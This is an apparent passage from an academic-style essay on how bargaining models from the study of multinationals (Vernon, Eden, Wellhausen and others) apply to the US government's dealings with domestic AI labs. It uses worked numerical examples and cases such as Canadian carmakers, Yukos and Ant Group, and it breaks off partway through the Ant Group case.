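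In its letter, Anthropic appealed to a shared interest and bargained at the same time. It warned that an electricity shortage might force American developers to move overseas, and added that authoritarian governments were already courting them. Such a move would harm the United States, so the warning appeals to the national interest. But it also reminds officials that the companies can go elsewhere, which is how a foreign investor bargains before it enters a country.

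Abiri thinks the companies' argument is wrong even on security grounds. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems narrowed from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and he doubts that such a brief lead can justify giving up safety rules. If he is right, a government that adopts the industry's view may be mistaken about its own interests. The weight *a* reflects what officials believe the firm's success is worth, which may be much more than the country gains from it.

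### The dispute over American multinationals

Scholars had a similar argument in the 1970s about American companies that invested abroad. Robert Gilpin, in *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975), argued that these firms had spread under the protection of American power and that Washington had encouraged them because they gave the country access to raw materials, earned foreign currency and extended its influence. But he also worried that the firms were taking capital and technology abroad at the expense of industry at home. The government and the firms could agree for years while the country's economic position weakened.

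Stephen Krasner disagreed in *Defending the National Interest* (1978), a study of US policy toward raw-materials investments. He found that officials had their own aims, above all broad foreign-policy goals such as containing communism, and sometimes pursued them against the companies' wishes. After Iran nationalized its oil in 1951, for example, the US government wanted American oil companies to join a consortium to run the industry there. The companies had plenty of oil elsewhere and were reluctant. They joined in 1954, after the government gave them antitrust clearance.

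Even in that case, the government had to offer something. Krasner thought the American state was weak in dealing with business and succeeded most when it did not need companies' active cooperation. In 1943, the US government tried to buy the American-owned oil concession in Saudi Arabia, but the plan failed partly because the companies resisted.

C. Fred Bergsten, Thomas Horst and Theodore Moran took a more case-by-case approach in *American Multinationals and American Interests* (1978), weighing the effects of foreign investment on matters such as jobs, exports, taxes and access to raw materials. They found that the firms' interests matched the nation's on some of these and conflicted on others, so they favored neither blanket support nor blanket restriction. Moran's earlier book on Chilean copper had helped to develop Vernon's model.

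All three books are about American firms abroad, so their findings may not carry over to a lab that does most of its work at home. Still, the most useful idea for AI seems to be that the overlap differs by issue, which means that a government has no single value of *a*. Officials might weigh a lab's success heavily when they approve a power plant and hardly at all when they decide who controls a weapon.

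Foreign governments can also link a state to its firms by treating the firms' abilities as the state's own, even when the state and the firms disagree. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the risk that a rival attacks the United States to stop it from acquiring overwhelming power through AI. The paper cites research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. The analysts treated a private company's abilities as an extension of American state power. This link need not help the companies, because a government has reason to restrain a lab, as well as to support it, if the lab's success could provoke an attack on the country.

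### The proposed grand bargain

The fullest recent plan for a partnership comes from Buchanan and Collins (2025), two officials who worked on AI in the Biden White House. They argue in *The AI Grand Bargain* that private money has taken American AI about as far as it can go without more help from the state. Buchanan discloses in the article that he advises AI companies, including Anthropic.

The government would help with electricity first. Anthropic estimated that AI would require 50 gigawatts of new power in the United States by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Officials would speed up permits and grid connections, and the companies would pay for the construction. The government would also admit more foreign scientists. According to a Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021, 70 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. The government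 would also share intelligence about hacking attempts, help vet staff and advise labs on stopping spies from stealing model weights.

In return, the companies would send technical experts to help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt frontier models. Companies working on national security would meet strict security standards, as other defense contractors do. The companies would also work more closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models, sometimes before release. Buchanan and Collins compare the arrangement with wartime production, when Ford built bombers for the government at a profit, and with the railroads of the 1800s, which private companies mostly planned and built under public safety rules.

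Vernon also described a firm and a state that each had something the other wanted. Buchanan and Collins add that cooperation could increase *S*, so both sides can gain. But they still have to divide the gain, and each would prefer a larger share. Suppose the grand bargain raises *S* from 100 to 120, with *a* at 0.2 and the other numbers as before. The firm gets 12.5 of the extra 20 and the state gets 7.5.

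Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of what partners might negotiate over. AI developers could opt in to oversight by government-authorized private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Both sides would benefit from clear standards, but they could easily disagree about how strict the oversight should be and how many lawsuits the protection should block. Developers would also have an outside option, since they could decline and remain under existing law.

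A defender of the partnership view can concede all this and still argue that Vernon's model is wrong about which side gains bargaining power. In his account, the foreign firm invests first, and the state can then change the terms. Under the grand bargain, the government provides some of its help early. Once a power plant it approved is running, the government cannot easily take that help back, whereas a company can slow or withdraw the experts it lends to the military. The firm might then have the advantage, though it would not necessarily keep it, because it will want permits for its next data center and visas for its next researchers. Buchanan and Collins expect "constant renegotiation and rebalancing".

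Their account also includes a case where, in their view, the industry's interests differed from the nation's. In July 2025, after heavy industry lobbying, the Trump administration reversed an April decision to cut China off from newer AI chips. The reversal gave chip companies a market and Chinese labs hardware that would help them catch up with American ones.

In the example, bargaining ends only if *a* reaches about two thirds, the point at which the firm gets the entire surplus. A government that valued Anthropic's success that much would be unlikely to have threatened the company as the Pentagon did in February 2026. But that dispute was about who decides how the military may use a model, and the formula covers only the division of a single pool of value. Officials can want Anthropic to prosper and still refuse to let it limit what they do.

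## The case for a revised model of political bargaining

A government and an AI lab have several bargains under way at once, so a dispute over one military contract need not decide the rest of their dealings. Some scholars of multinational business have rebuilt Vernon's model around this observation. They keep the idea that bargaining power decides the terms, but drop the single negotiation over entry and treat foreignness as one variable among several. Because that variable can be zero, the revised model can also cover a government and its own firms. These scholars wrote about foreign carmakers and mining companies, so their work needs some adjustment to apply to domestic AI labs.

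### Many bargains in place of one

By the early 2000s, most of the field thought that the obsolescing bargain model was no longer useful. Governments seldom negotiated over a foreign firm's entry, except where cities competed for a new plant, and the bargains they made seldom obsolesced. In *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) argued that the core of the model was still sound, because the outcome of a negotiation depends on each side's goals, resources and constraints, whether or not it concerns entry and whichever way the terms later move. They called their revised version the political bargaining model and kept Vernon's as a "useful but rare case" within it.

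In the revised model, firms and governments negotiate repeatedly over many policies, usually ones that affect a whole industry. Firms sometimes lobby together and sometimes against each other. Earlier researchers judged the outcome of bargaining by how much of its subsidiary the foreign parent still owned. Eden and colleagues judge it by whose goals the final policy comes closest to meeting, and both sides can win.

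Vernon assumed that the two sides' goals conflict. The revised model assumes only that their goals differ, so they may align on one policy and conflict on the next. Besides profit and market power, a foreign firm wants legitimacy, meaning that officials and the public accept it as they would a local firm. Until they do, it faces the liability of foreignness, the extra cost and political exposure of being foreign.

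A firm's resources include relationships, know-how that others cannot easily copy, and property such as patents. Relationships can matter a great deal. When Chile nationalized the American copper companies in 1971, Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had built none and got nothing.

A resource gives a firm power only to the extent that the government wants it and cannot get it elsewhere. Even then, constraints may stop the firm from using that power. For example, a treaty can restrict what a government may do, and an old contract can limit what either side can offer in a new one. Scholars call this last constraint governance inseparability.

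| Element | Foreign firm in a host state | AI firm in its home state |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's goals | Profit, market power, acceptance as a local firm | Profit, market power, a say in how customers use its models |
| Government's goals | Jobs, technology, national competitiveness | Military use, security, growth, a lead over rivals |
| Firm's resources | Patents, know-how, local alliances | Model weights, researchers' unwritten knowledge, ties to officials |
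| Government's resources | Its market, raw materials, labor | Contracts, export permission, power permits, visas |
| Constraints | Treaties, the firm's home government, earlier agreements | Courts, legislators, earlier contracts |
| Foreignness | High at entry, lower as the firm gains acceptance | Zero |

Setting foreignness to zero removes a disadvantage for the firm, but also some protection. A domestic firm has no other government to complain on its behalf, and no group of firms from the same foreign country to penalize the state for breaking a contract. Being domestic also doesn't guarantee legitimacy. In the model, a firm gains legitimacy by fitting in with a country's institutions and keeping people there content, and a firm founded in the country can fail at both. Officials who decide that a lab is working against them may treat it much as they would an outsider.

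In the revised model, the terms can also shift toward either side after a firm invests. Eden and colleagues cite a study of Mexico by Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe, which found that the government was strongest when foreign carmakers were trying to enter the country. The carmakers gained power once they had close ties to local suppliers and dealers. The US government's dependence on Claude inside classified systems could likewise strengthen Anthropic's position.

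### Insiders and outsiders in the Canadian car industry

Eden and Molot's *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (2002) is the most detailed test of these ideas. It traces Canadian policy toward carmakers from the early 1900s to 2001, using published sources and private interviews, and compares nine policy outcomes with five propositions. The Big Three (Ford, General Motors and Chrysler) came first and controlled almost 85 per cent of the industry by 1929. Honda, Toyota and Hyundai built plants in the mid-1980s.

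All six companies were foreign, but the Big Three had become insiders, meaning Canada treated them as domestic firms. Eden and Molot expected the first companies to get good terms on entry and the latecomers to get worse ones. They expected later disputes to favor the insiders until the latecomers had equal standing. They also expected a home government's intervention to help its firms, especially if that country mattered to Canada, and international agreements to limit what anyone could win.

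| Bargain | Result | Whom it favored |
|---|---|---|
| Entry of the American firms, early 1900s | Production behind a tariff of up to 35 per cent | Big Three |
| Auto Pact with the United States, 1965 | Duty-free trade in return for production commitments | Big Three |
| Limits on Japanese car exports, 1981 | Less competition from imports | Big Three |
| Entry of the Asian firms, mid-1980s | Duty refunds worth nearly as much as Auto Pact status | Latecomers |
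| Free trade agreement with the United States, 1989 | Refunds to end, Asian firms kept out of the Auto Pact | Big Three |
| Honda Civic dispute, 1990 | Canada backed Honda against a US customs claim | Latecomers |
| North American Free Trade Agreement, 1994 | Required regional content up from 50 to 62.5 per cent | Big Three |
| Tariff on imported parts, 1993–1997 | Canada abolished it | Latecomers |
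| Tariff on imported vehicles, 1996–2001 | Canada ended the Auto Pact and kept the tariff | Big Three |

The insiders did better in six of the nine. The last result is the least obvious, because the Big Three lost a privilege they had held for 35 years. Japan and the European Union had won a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against the Auto Pact, which let the Big Three import cars duty-free while others paid. Canada could comply by abolishing the tariff or by charging everyone, and it chose to charge everyone 6.1 per cent. This cost the Big Three little, since the Asian companies brought in about 90 per cent of imported vehicles, and it still protected the cars the Big Three built in North America.

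Eden and Molot argue that insider status matters more than nationality. If the first firms in an industry are local, they are "insiders par excellence" and should get even better terms than foreign firms that have gained acceptance. The argument from jurisdiction instead predicts that local firms will get worse terms than foreign ones.

The Canadian evidence cannot settle the matter because the Big Three had bought up all the domestic carmakers by the 1920s, leaving no Canadian company to compare with them. Eden and Molot also allow for an exception that could apply to AI. If the first firms become an entrenched monopoly that relies on its position for profits, the government will welcome newcomers and offer them terms at least as good as the first firms received.

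### When there is no second government

Many of the Canadian results followed from deals between governments. Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing ‘Bargaining Model’?*, built a general two-tier model from such cases. In the first tier, the host and home governments negotiate general rules on foreign investment, either directly or through bodies such as the WTO and the World Bank. In the second tier, a company negotiates with the host government within those rules. Ramamurti had in mind developing host countries and industrialized home countries, and expected the first tier to open some industries and some pairs of countries to investment more than others.

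When a firm bargains with its home state, the first tier has only one government in it. No foreign state has negotiated rules with the United States on how Washington must treat OpenAI. A domestic statute can serve a similar purpose, because Congress sets limits within which agencies deal with the labs. But a government that breaks a deal with another government risks retaliation, whereas Congress can rewrite its own statute, and the firms can lobby it to do so.

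The first tier, bargaining between governments, still applies when a lab wants something abroad. A lab that hopes to sell in Europe or the Gulf depends partly on agreements between its home government and others. The home government therefore represents the lab abroad while also bargaining against it at home, and it can make its help abroad conditional on concessions at home. A mining company in a dispute with Chile did not face this problem, because it did not rely on Chile to represent it to other governments.

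Home governments can also narrow their firms' choices abroad. *Geopolitical alignment, outside options, and inward FDI* (Bhaumik, Driffield and colleagues, 2025) observes that the United States and China increasingly expect their firms to be wary of trading with or investing in the rival bloc, especially in strategic sectors. This expectation reduces the firm's outside option, *f* in the bargaining formula, before talks begin.

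### The domestic firm as the alternative

The state's outside option, *s*, needs as much attention as the firm's. Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2024), in *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE-state bargaining*, use the same Nash rule behind the formula in the earlier examples. In their model, bargaining power follows from both sides' outside options. Earlier scholars had often set those options to zero and summed up bargaining power in a single number set outside the model.

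For a host government, the alternative to a multinational may be a domestic company. That company need not be as good. Politicians may prefer it because they want a national champion, or because it can reward them more reliably. Bhaumik and colleagues write the government's aim as

*U = w × (citizens' welfare) + (1 − w) × (private benefits to the political elite)*

where *w* runs from 0 in a perfect autocracy to 1 in a perfect democracy. A government with a low *w* may value a well-connected local firm above a more capable foreign one, which raises *s* and leaves the foreign firm with less.

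When a government bargains with its own AI lab, it is already dealing with a domestic company, so its alternative has to be another lab, an open model that the government can run itself, or a foreign supplier. Suppose *S* is 100 and *f* is 5, as before. If a rival lab would take over the work, *s* might be 30, and the first lab gets 37.5. If all the labs hold out together, *s* might fall to 10, and they get 47.5 between them for the same work.

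Judging by the numbers, a government will probably prefer to deal with labs one at a time, and labs will probably do better if they bargain as an industry. The political bargaining model is mainly about industry-wide policy, so it may not account for the government's best tactic. For instance, it would be a poor guide to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic if officials could give the work to a competitor.

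The two groups of scholars also disagree about lobbying. Eden and colleagues expect firms to shape policy over many rounds. Bhaumik and colleagues think lobbying has only a marginal effect, because governments decide the big questions, such as whether to admit foreign capital to an industry, for reasons of political survival. The Canadian case partly supports both views. Lobbying by the Big Three helped to tighten the content rules, but Ottawa abolished the parts tariff over their loud objections because it wanted to keep the Asian plants. A lab could shape many details of a policy on military AI and still have no influence over whether the government adopts it.

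### Trading one issue for another

Repeated bargaining over many policies also lets the parties trade a concession on one for a concession on another. Suppose a government wants wider military use of a lab's model and the lab wants permission to export it. The table shows invented scores for each change, measured against what happens without a deal.

| Change | Government | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Wider military use | +40 | −15 |
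| Export permission | −10 | +30 |
| Both together | +30 | +15 |

Military use means a loss of 15 for the firm, because some of its staff and customers object, and exports mean a loss of 10 for the government, because a rival might learn from the model. If the two sides discuss each issue separately and neither can pay the other, both requests fail, because neither side will accept a loss without getting something in return. Agreeing to both requests together leaves both sides better off.

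They could also agree to part of each concession. Let *x* be the share of the wider military use that the firm allows and *y* the share of the export permission that the government grants, each between 0 and 1. The government gains *40x − 10y* and the firm gains *30y − 15x*. Both gain whenever *y* is more than half of *x* and less than four times *x*. Under Nash's rule, they make the full trade, *x = y = 1*, where the product of their gains is 30 × 15 = 450.

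The trade works because the two sides rank the issues differently. The government gains four times as much from military use as it loses from exports, while the firm gains twice as much from exports as it loses from military use. *Multi-Issue Bargaining and Linked Agendas*, a formal model of two countries negotiating over two issues, calls this difference "comparative interest". The concept is modeled on David Ricardo's comparative advantage, in which two countries gain from trade because their relative costs differ.

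Both sides gained from the deal, and the government gained twice as much as the firm, but this is only visible when the issues are considered together. Someone who studied only military use would see that the firm gave up 15 and got nothing, and might conclude that its terms had obsolesced. Someone who studied only exports would see the government give up 10 to please a company, which would look like the structural power of business.

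Even someone who sees both issues can misjudge the outcome without knowing where the parties started. Suppose the firm already exports freely when the government gains the power to stop it. If talks fail, the government will use that power, because ending exports is worth 10 to it. The firm would lose 30 by refusing wider military use and 15 by allowing it and keeping its exports, so it agrees. The final package is the same as in the previous example, but the firm is now 15 worse off than when it started, and the government is 40 better off.

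*An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) argued that most well-known proposals to link issues came from countries trying to extend their power in one area into others, but that linkage can also make more mutually beneficial agreements possible. An order such as the US export-control directive of June 2026 can turn a mutually beneficial trade into an extension of power, because it lets the government withhold something the firm previously had without bargaining for it. Washington has already exchanged export permission for concessions from chip companies.

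In the second version of the example, a new legal power worsens the firm's terms after it has built its business. The timing matches Vernon's prediction, but the firm would have lost the same 15 if it had no sunk assets. Prediction 2 would therefore appear to succeed for a reason unrelated to the obsolescing bargain.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, pointed out that the parties often choose which issues and participants to include, and that this choice can decide the outcome. A home government has unusually many issues to choose from, since it also handles the lab's visas, power permits and taxes. This may be the soundest part of the argument from jurisdiction. The government's advantage would come from the number of issues it can add to a negotiation, and it could use this without seizing anything.

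Adding issues can backfire, though. Suppose exports would benefit the government by 5 and the firm by 30, so both would agree to them. If officials insist on tying exports to a military use that would leave the firm 35 worse off, the firm refuses the package and both lose the export deal. Linking issues also requires coordination. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles export licenses and the Pentagon buys the models. Unless someone above them connects the two negotiations, each may bargain separately.

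### Whether the model can be wrong

A theory with this many variables might be able to explain anything. An analyst can say that a constraint kept a lab with valuable technology from using its power if it gets poor terms, or that its resources were decisive if it gets good ones. The winner is defined as the side whose goals the outcome comes closest to meeting, so an analyst who infers those goals afterwards can make either side the winner. Vernon's model is a special case of the new one, so even a bargain that obsolesces is no evidence against it.

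The Canadian study shows how easily this can happen. Three of the nine outcomes went against the propositions, and Eden and Molot explained each one afterwards. They suggest that the Asian firms got good terms on entry because the Big Three did not lobby against them and the negotiators kept the terms secret. Canada later backed Honda and abolished the parts tariff because it had come to see the Asian firms as insiders.

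That last explanation is partly circular, since Canada's support for Honda is also one of the main signs that its view had changed. The Asian companies had by then delivered the investment they had promised, which is some independent evidence of the change, but two of the three later outcomes favored the Big Three again. The study already used five factors to explain nine outcomes, and adding lobbying effort and secrecy makes seven. Nine decisions about one industry in one country cannot show how much each factor mattered.

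Still, the propositions did rule some outcomes out, since they failed three times. Other researchers have also tested bargaining power with variables they could measure without knowing who won. *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* (Fagre and Wells, 1982) found that the foreign-owned share of a subsidiary varied with the parent's level of technology, the range of its products, how much the subsidiary exported to the rest of the company and how much competition it faced. Even the weight *w* can be estimated. According to Bhaumik and colleagues, economists have found a higher weight on citizens' welfare in the United States than in China or Turkey, and a higher one in Turkey under democracy than under dictatorship.

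Fagre and Wells could run their test because ownership is a percentage, which can be compared across companies. The political bargaining model drops that measure so that it can cover tariffs, content rules and everything else that firms and governments argue about. This broader scope lets the model cover home governments and their AI labs, but it also makes the model hard to test, because a lab that remains wholly private may win or lose a great deal in its dealings with the state without any change in its ownership share.

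A fair test would therefore have to fix the variables first. Before a decision, an analyst could take each side's goals from its letters, contracts and public demands, list the other suppliers available to the government, and record which issues were open and what would happen without a deal. Ties to officials would need the same treatment, because otherwise "relational resources" can account for any favor a lab receives. With that done, several observations would count against the model:

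- A lab's rivals fall behind, the government has nowhere else to go, and the lab's terms still get worse on every open issue, although the government has gained no new powers.
- A government gives a foreign lab better terms than a home lab with equally good models, equally good alternatives and no monopoly to break.
- Concessions on one issue never come with movement on another, even when the same officials control both. Separate one-issue models would then do just as well.
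- Labs' terms worsen across most policies after they build their data centers, while the government's alternatives and legal powers stay the same. Vernon's "rare case" would then be the usual one.

The last of these would be the most damaging, since it would mean the original model needed no revision to work at home. It is also hard to observe, because in 2026 the labs were building data centers while the government was acquiring new powers over their exports.

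## Whether domestic nationality protects a firm

Eden and Molot expected a country's own firms to get the best terms, but Canada had no domestic carmakers left to compare with the foreign ones. Prediction 5 also suggests that domestic firms are safer. If foreign owners are easy political targets because they cannot vote, a firm whose owners and staff can vote should be less vulnerable. But under the same prediction, a foreign firm's home government will defend it, and a firm in trouble with its own government has no such defender.

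### The liability of foreignness

The economist Stephen Hymer described the extra costs of being foreign in his 1960 doctoral thesis, and the management scholar Srilata Zaheer popularized the term "liability of foreignness" in 1995. She traced these costs to distance, unfamiliarity with the host country, a lack of acceptance there, and the home government's restrictions on what the firm may sell abroad. Only the lack of acceptance resembles Vernon's idea that a foreign firm is an easy political target. The US government imposes a cost of foreignness on an American AI lab when it requires an export license to serve a customer in Europe.

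The penalty also depends on the firm's home country. *Overcoming Liabilities of Foreignness* (Liou, 2025) discusses emerging-market multinationals, whose difficulties in rich countries are partly tied to where they come from.

Some evidence suggests that American officials treat foreign firms as politically safe targets. *The Political Economy of Anti Bribery Enforcement* followed 8,677 listed companies with subsidiaries in the United States and abroad from 1985 to 2017, and matched the subsidiaries' locations to state election calendars. In the year before an election, the probability of enforcement rose by 20 per cent for foreign companies, with no such rise for American ones. This is consistent with the idea that punishing foreign firms loses few votes, but it concerns the timing of enforcement and does not show whether foreign firms fare worse overall.

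Voters seem to matter in other countries too. *Is the World Flat* used a World Bank survey from 1999 and 2000 to study government interference in companies' employment decisions. Governments that were more accountable to voters interfered less, and domestic firms benefited more than foreign ones. Corruption had the same effect, so domestic firms may have gained from their connections as well as their votes.

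### The shield of nationality

A foreign nationality can also protect a firm. In *The Shield of Nationality*, a 2015 book on broken contracts in emerging economies, Wellhausen argues that firms from the same country defend one another. They often rely on the same investment treaty and diplomatic relations, so when a government breaks a contract with one of them, the others take it as a warning. They may stop reinvesting, leave, or complain through their embassy and business associations, while firms of other nationalities mostly do nothing.

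Her book counts at least 150 nationalized investments and well over 550 public lawsuits by foreign investors between 1990 and 2013, in some 110 countries. She defines a breach as anything the foreign firm regards as expropriation, whether or not a tribunal agrees. For the dissertation that preceded the book, *When Governments Break Contracts* (2012), she analyzed investment figures and conducted more than 130 interviews with foreign investors in Ukraine, Moldova and Romania. After a breach, investment fell among firms that shared the victim's nationality. Protests were stronger and worked better where investors came from fewer countries, because a government facing many nationalities could mistreat one group without frightening the rest.

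The US response to Argentina's unpaid debts shows what a powerful home government can do for its firms. Argentina stopped paying its bills in the economic crisis of the early 2000s, and dozens of multinationals sued. By March 2012, it was six years overdue on awards totaling $300 million to an American gas company and an American water company. In response, President Obama suspended Argentina's trade benefits.

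An Estonian casino company in Ukraine had much less protection. In May 2009, after a fire killed nine people at a Russian-owned casino, Ukraine ordered all gambling establishments to close. Almost half of the country's casinos reopened within a day, including other branches of the Russian firm. The Estonian company obeyed the order, waited 27 days and sold its business, claiming losses of about $28 million.

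A firm dealing with its own government lacks this protection, and investment treaties generally cover only foreign investors. A home government can even act against its firm abroad. Kazakhstan nationalized the assets of Ascom, a private Moldovan oil and gas company, after Moldova's president wrote to Kazakhstan's president urging this.

Domestic firms have more trouble taking their business elsewhere than foreign investors do. This weakens a possible defense of prediction 5, that a domestic firm has thousands of compatriots who should all be alarmed when the government breaks its word to one of them. Wellhausen also found that firms in the same industry do not protect each other's contracts, because a competitor can gain from the victim's loss, as an AI lab's domestic rivals would by taking over its contracts.

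A short calculation puts the two kinds of protection together. Suppose a government gains *G* by breaking its word to a firm. It loses *V* in votes and political support, *C* because other firms invest less, *D* from diplomatic retaliation and *P* in compensation that it actually pays. It breaks its word if

*G > V + C + D + P*

In the table, *G* is 20 and the other numbers are invented.

| Firm | *V* | *C* | *D* | *P* | Total cost | Does the government break its word? |
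|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, with a powerful home government | 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 22 | No |
| Foreign, with a weak home government | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| Domestic, popular with voters | 15 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 24 | No |
| Domestic, with little public support | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 | Yes |

In this example, a domestic firm that voters don't care about is exactly as exposed to exploitation as a foreign firm with a weak home government. The model's prediction that foreigners are easier to exploit assumes that domestic owners have political support, which a few very rich founders may lack.

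### How foreign and domestic firms fare

In developing countries, foreign firms mostly do not report worse treatment than similar local ones, which suggests that being foreign is not mainly a handicap. Aisbett and Poulsen (2016), in *Relative Treatment of Aliens*, used World Bank interviews with managers of more than 130,000 firms in 135 countries, about a tenth of which had foreign owners.

Foreign firms tend to be larger and to export more, which could affect their treatment regardless of ownership. Aisbett and Poulsen therefore compared each foreign firm only with domestic firms of the same size group, industry, legal form, export status and level of state ownership. The table shows the results of their strictest comparison, which also required the firms to be in the same city or region.

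| What managers reported | Foreign firms relative to similar domestic firms | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Officials interpret rules predictably | 8.1% more likely to agree | Foreign |
| Tax rates are a serious obstacle | 10.5% less likely to agree | Foreign |
| Tax administration is a serious obstacle | 6.5% less likely to agree | Foreign |
| Political instability is a serious obstacle | 6.5% less likely to agree | Foreign |
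| Courts are fair | 4.0% more likely to agree | No clear difference |
| Corruption is a serious obstacle | 2.1% less likely to agree | No clear difference |
| Wait for an operating license | 9.5% more days | Domestic |
| Wait for an import license | 5.2% more days | Domestic |

The percentages are relative, so if 50 per cent of domestic firms called tax rates a serious obstacle, about 45 per cent of similar foreign firms would. The differences are modest, but most favor foreign firms, and the advantage was largest in the poorest countries. In a separate survey, more than 300 lawyers in six developing countries generally thought that officials favored foreign investors, except in Brazil and South Africa, where they saw a very slight preference for local firms.

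Wellhausen found that governments were more likely to break contracts with foreign firms than with domestic ones. When Aisbett and Poulsen rechecked this result, taking account of firm size and government ownership, the difference disappeared. Their finding weakens the claim that governments single out foreign firms, but it does not affect Wellhausen's argument about how firms of one nationality respond to a breach.

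The survey covered only firms still in business, so it left out those that a government had destroyed or driven out, which matter most for this question. Between 20 and 50 per cent of the foreign firms had no similar domestic firm to compare them with, and a frontier AI lab would probably have the same problem. All of the countries were developing ones, and a government short of capital has more reason to please foreign firms than the US government does.

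Studies of an older World Bank survey reached similar conclusions. Huang, in *Are Foreign Firms Privileged By Their Host Governments*, found that foreign firms in 81 countries reported lighter regulation than domestic ones. In a draft of the same paper, Huang (2005) also found that this advantage was especially large over domestic firms with little political power. Desbordes and Vauday (2007), in *The Political Influence of Foreign Firms in Developing Countries*, attributed foreign firms' tax and regulatory advantages in 48 countries partly to the better terms they negotiated on entry. That fits prediction 1, and a lab founded at home never had the chance to negotiate such terms. Because both studies used the same survey, they do not independently confirm each other.

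In his 2003 book *Selling China*, Huang had already argued that Chinese policy in the 1990s favored state-owned companies first, foreign companies second and domestic private firms last. He suggested in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that politicians who want control may prefer foreigners because they stay out of domestic politics. By this reasoning, the political voice that should protect a domestic firm under prediction 5 can instead make it a threat.

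Emma Aisbett's earlier study, *Foreign Firms* (2009), comes closest to the position of an AI lab because it separates multinationals operating at home from those operating abroad. It uses answers from more than 10,000 firms in 80 countries about how much influence they had over new laws and how often officials intervened in their decisions on matters such as prices, wages and investment. Multinationals in their home country reported the most influence, followed by multinationals abroad, and then by purely domestic firms and foreign firms that were not part of a multinational. Home multinationals led only in services, which would include most of what AI labs sell.

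The influential firms also reported the most government intervention, except for multinationals abroad, which had plenty of influence but relatively little intervention. Aisbett thought this was consistent with their ability to leave. For large firms at home, political influence and government intervention seem to go together. We cannot tell from the survey whether influence attracts intervention or whether the firms that face the most intervention learn to lobby.

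Rich countries may treat some foreign firms worse than domestic ones. In *Powerful Multinational or Persecuted Foreigners*, Aisbett (2010) found that in countries belonging to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, foreign firms outside a multinational group had less influence than domestic firms. Subsidiaries of multinationals did not have this disadvantage, and she found no bias against foreign firms outside the OECD. Her result is rather fragile, since a conference version of the research from the same year reported no significant disadvantage for any kind of foreign firm.

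Together with the bribery cases, the OECD finding gives the prediction some support in the countries where most frontier labs have their headquarters. An American lab probably has more influence in Washington than a foreign start-up. That influence may not protect it in a serious conflict, and surveys of surviving firms are poor evidence about such conflicts.

### Yukos

Yukos was Russia's largest private oil producer. In 2003, Russian authorities arrested its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a fierce critic of President Vladimir Putin. According to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025), the Kremlin then drove the company into bankruptcy by 2006 with multibillion-dollar claims for allegedly unpaid taxes. The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026) reports that the company's main production unit went to auction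 and that the state oil company Rosneft later acquired it at a discount of more than 60 per cent.

Much of this resembles Vernon's account of a foreign oil company. The wells could not move, and the Russian state knew how to run an oil business and had a state company ready to take over. Russian nationality did not save Yukos, and may have made its position worse. Khodorkovsky could finance opposition politics, which a foreign oil executive would hardly have dared to do. Many Russians also resented the privatizations of the 1990s, through which he and his partners had acquired the company, so the state lost little support by attacking it. Politics may explain the timing better than sunk assets do, since the wells had been just as immovable in 2000.

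Yukos's main shareholders could bring claims as foreign investors, a protection that most domestic owners lack. Hulley Enterprises and Veteran Petroleum were registered in Cyprus and Yukos Universal in the Isle of Man, although Russian businessmen were behind all three. The companies brought their claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy. On 18 July 2014, a tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had unlawfully expropriated their investment and ordered it to pay just over $50 billion. Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* calls this the largest sum in the history of investment treaty arbitration.

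Russian citizens who owned Yukos shares directly could not bring that claim. The European Court of Human Rights separately awarded about €1.9 billion to all the shareholders in 2014, but Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that the country did not have to pay.

Russia fought the larger award in the Dutch courts for a decade. An appeal court reinstated the award in 2020, and a court in Amsterdam dismissed Russia's final claim in February 2024 (The Jerusalem Post). The Dutch Supreme Court rejected the last appeal in October 2025, calling this "a definitive end" to the fight over the award (AP, 2025). By then Russia owed more than $65 billion, including interest.

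Collecting the money has been much harder. In March 2026, the High Court in London allowed the shareholders to pursue Russian state assets in Britain. Russia had argued that the shareholders' previous owners had committed fraud, but the judge, Robert Bright, ruled that this was no defense. Russia appealed, and on 22 October 2026 the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security because of a "real risk" that it would refuse to pay if it lost (Simson, 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). A federal court in Washington has also considered pausing the shareholders' American suit until an appeal court rules in a parallel case (Law360, *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*).

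The Moscow Times found that the shareholders had recovered about $1.9 million by March 2026, mostly by selling vodka trademarks. That is roughly three cents for every thousand dollars they are owed. In the earlier calculation, *P* counts only compensation a government actually pays, and for Russia it has so far been close to zero.

The three companies were legally foreign but had little of the protection Wellhausen describes. Cyprus and the Isle of Man had neither the power nor much reason to punish Russia on behalf of Russian oligarchs, so *D* was also close to zero.

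### Ant Group and Alibaba

China pressed two of its most successful private companies without taking over either one. Ant Group runs Alipay, a payment app with more than a billion users. Ant grew out of Alibaba, the online retailer Jack Ma founded. In autumn 2020, Ant was preparing to raise more than $34 billion by listing its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest stock-market debut in history.

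In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October, Ma accused Chinese banks of having a pawnshop mentality and criticized financial regulators. Officials summoned him and two Ant executives on 2 November. The next day, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to begin.

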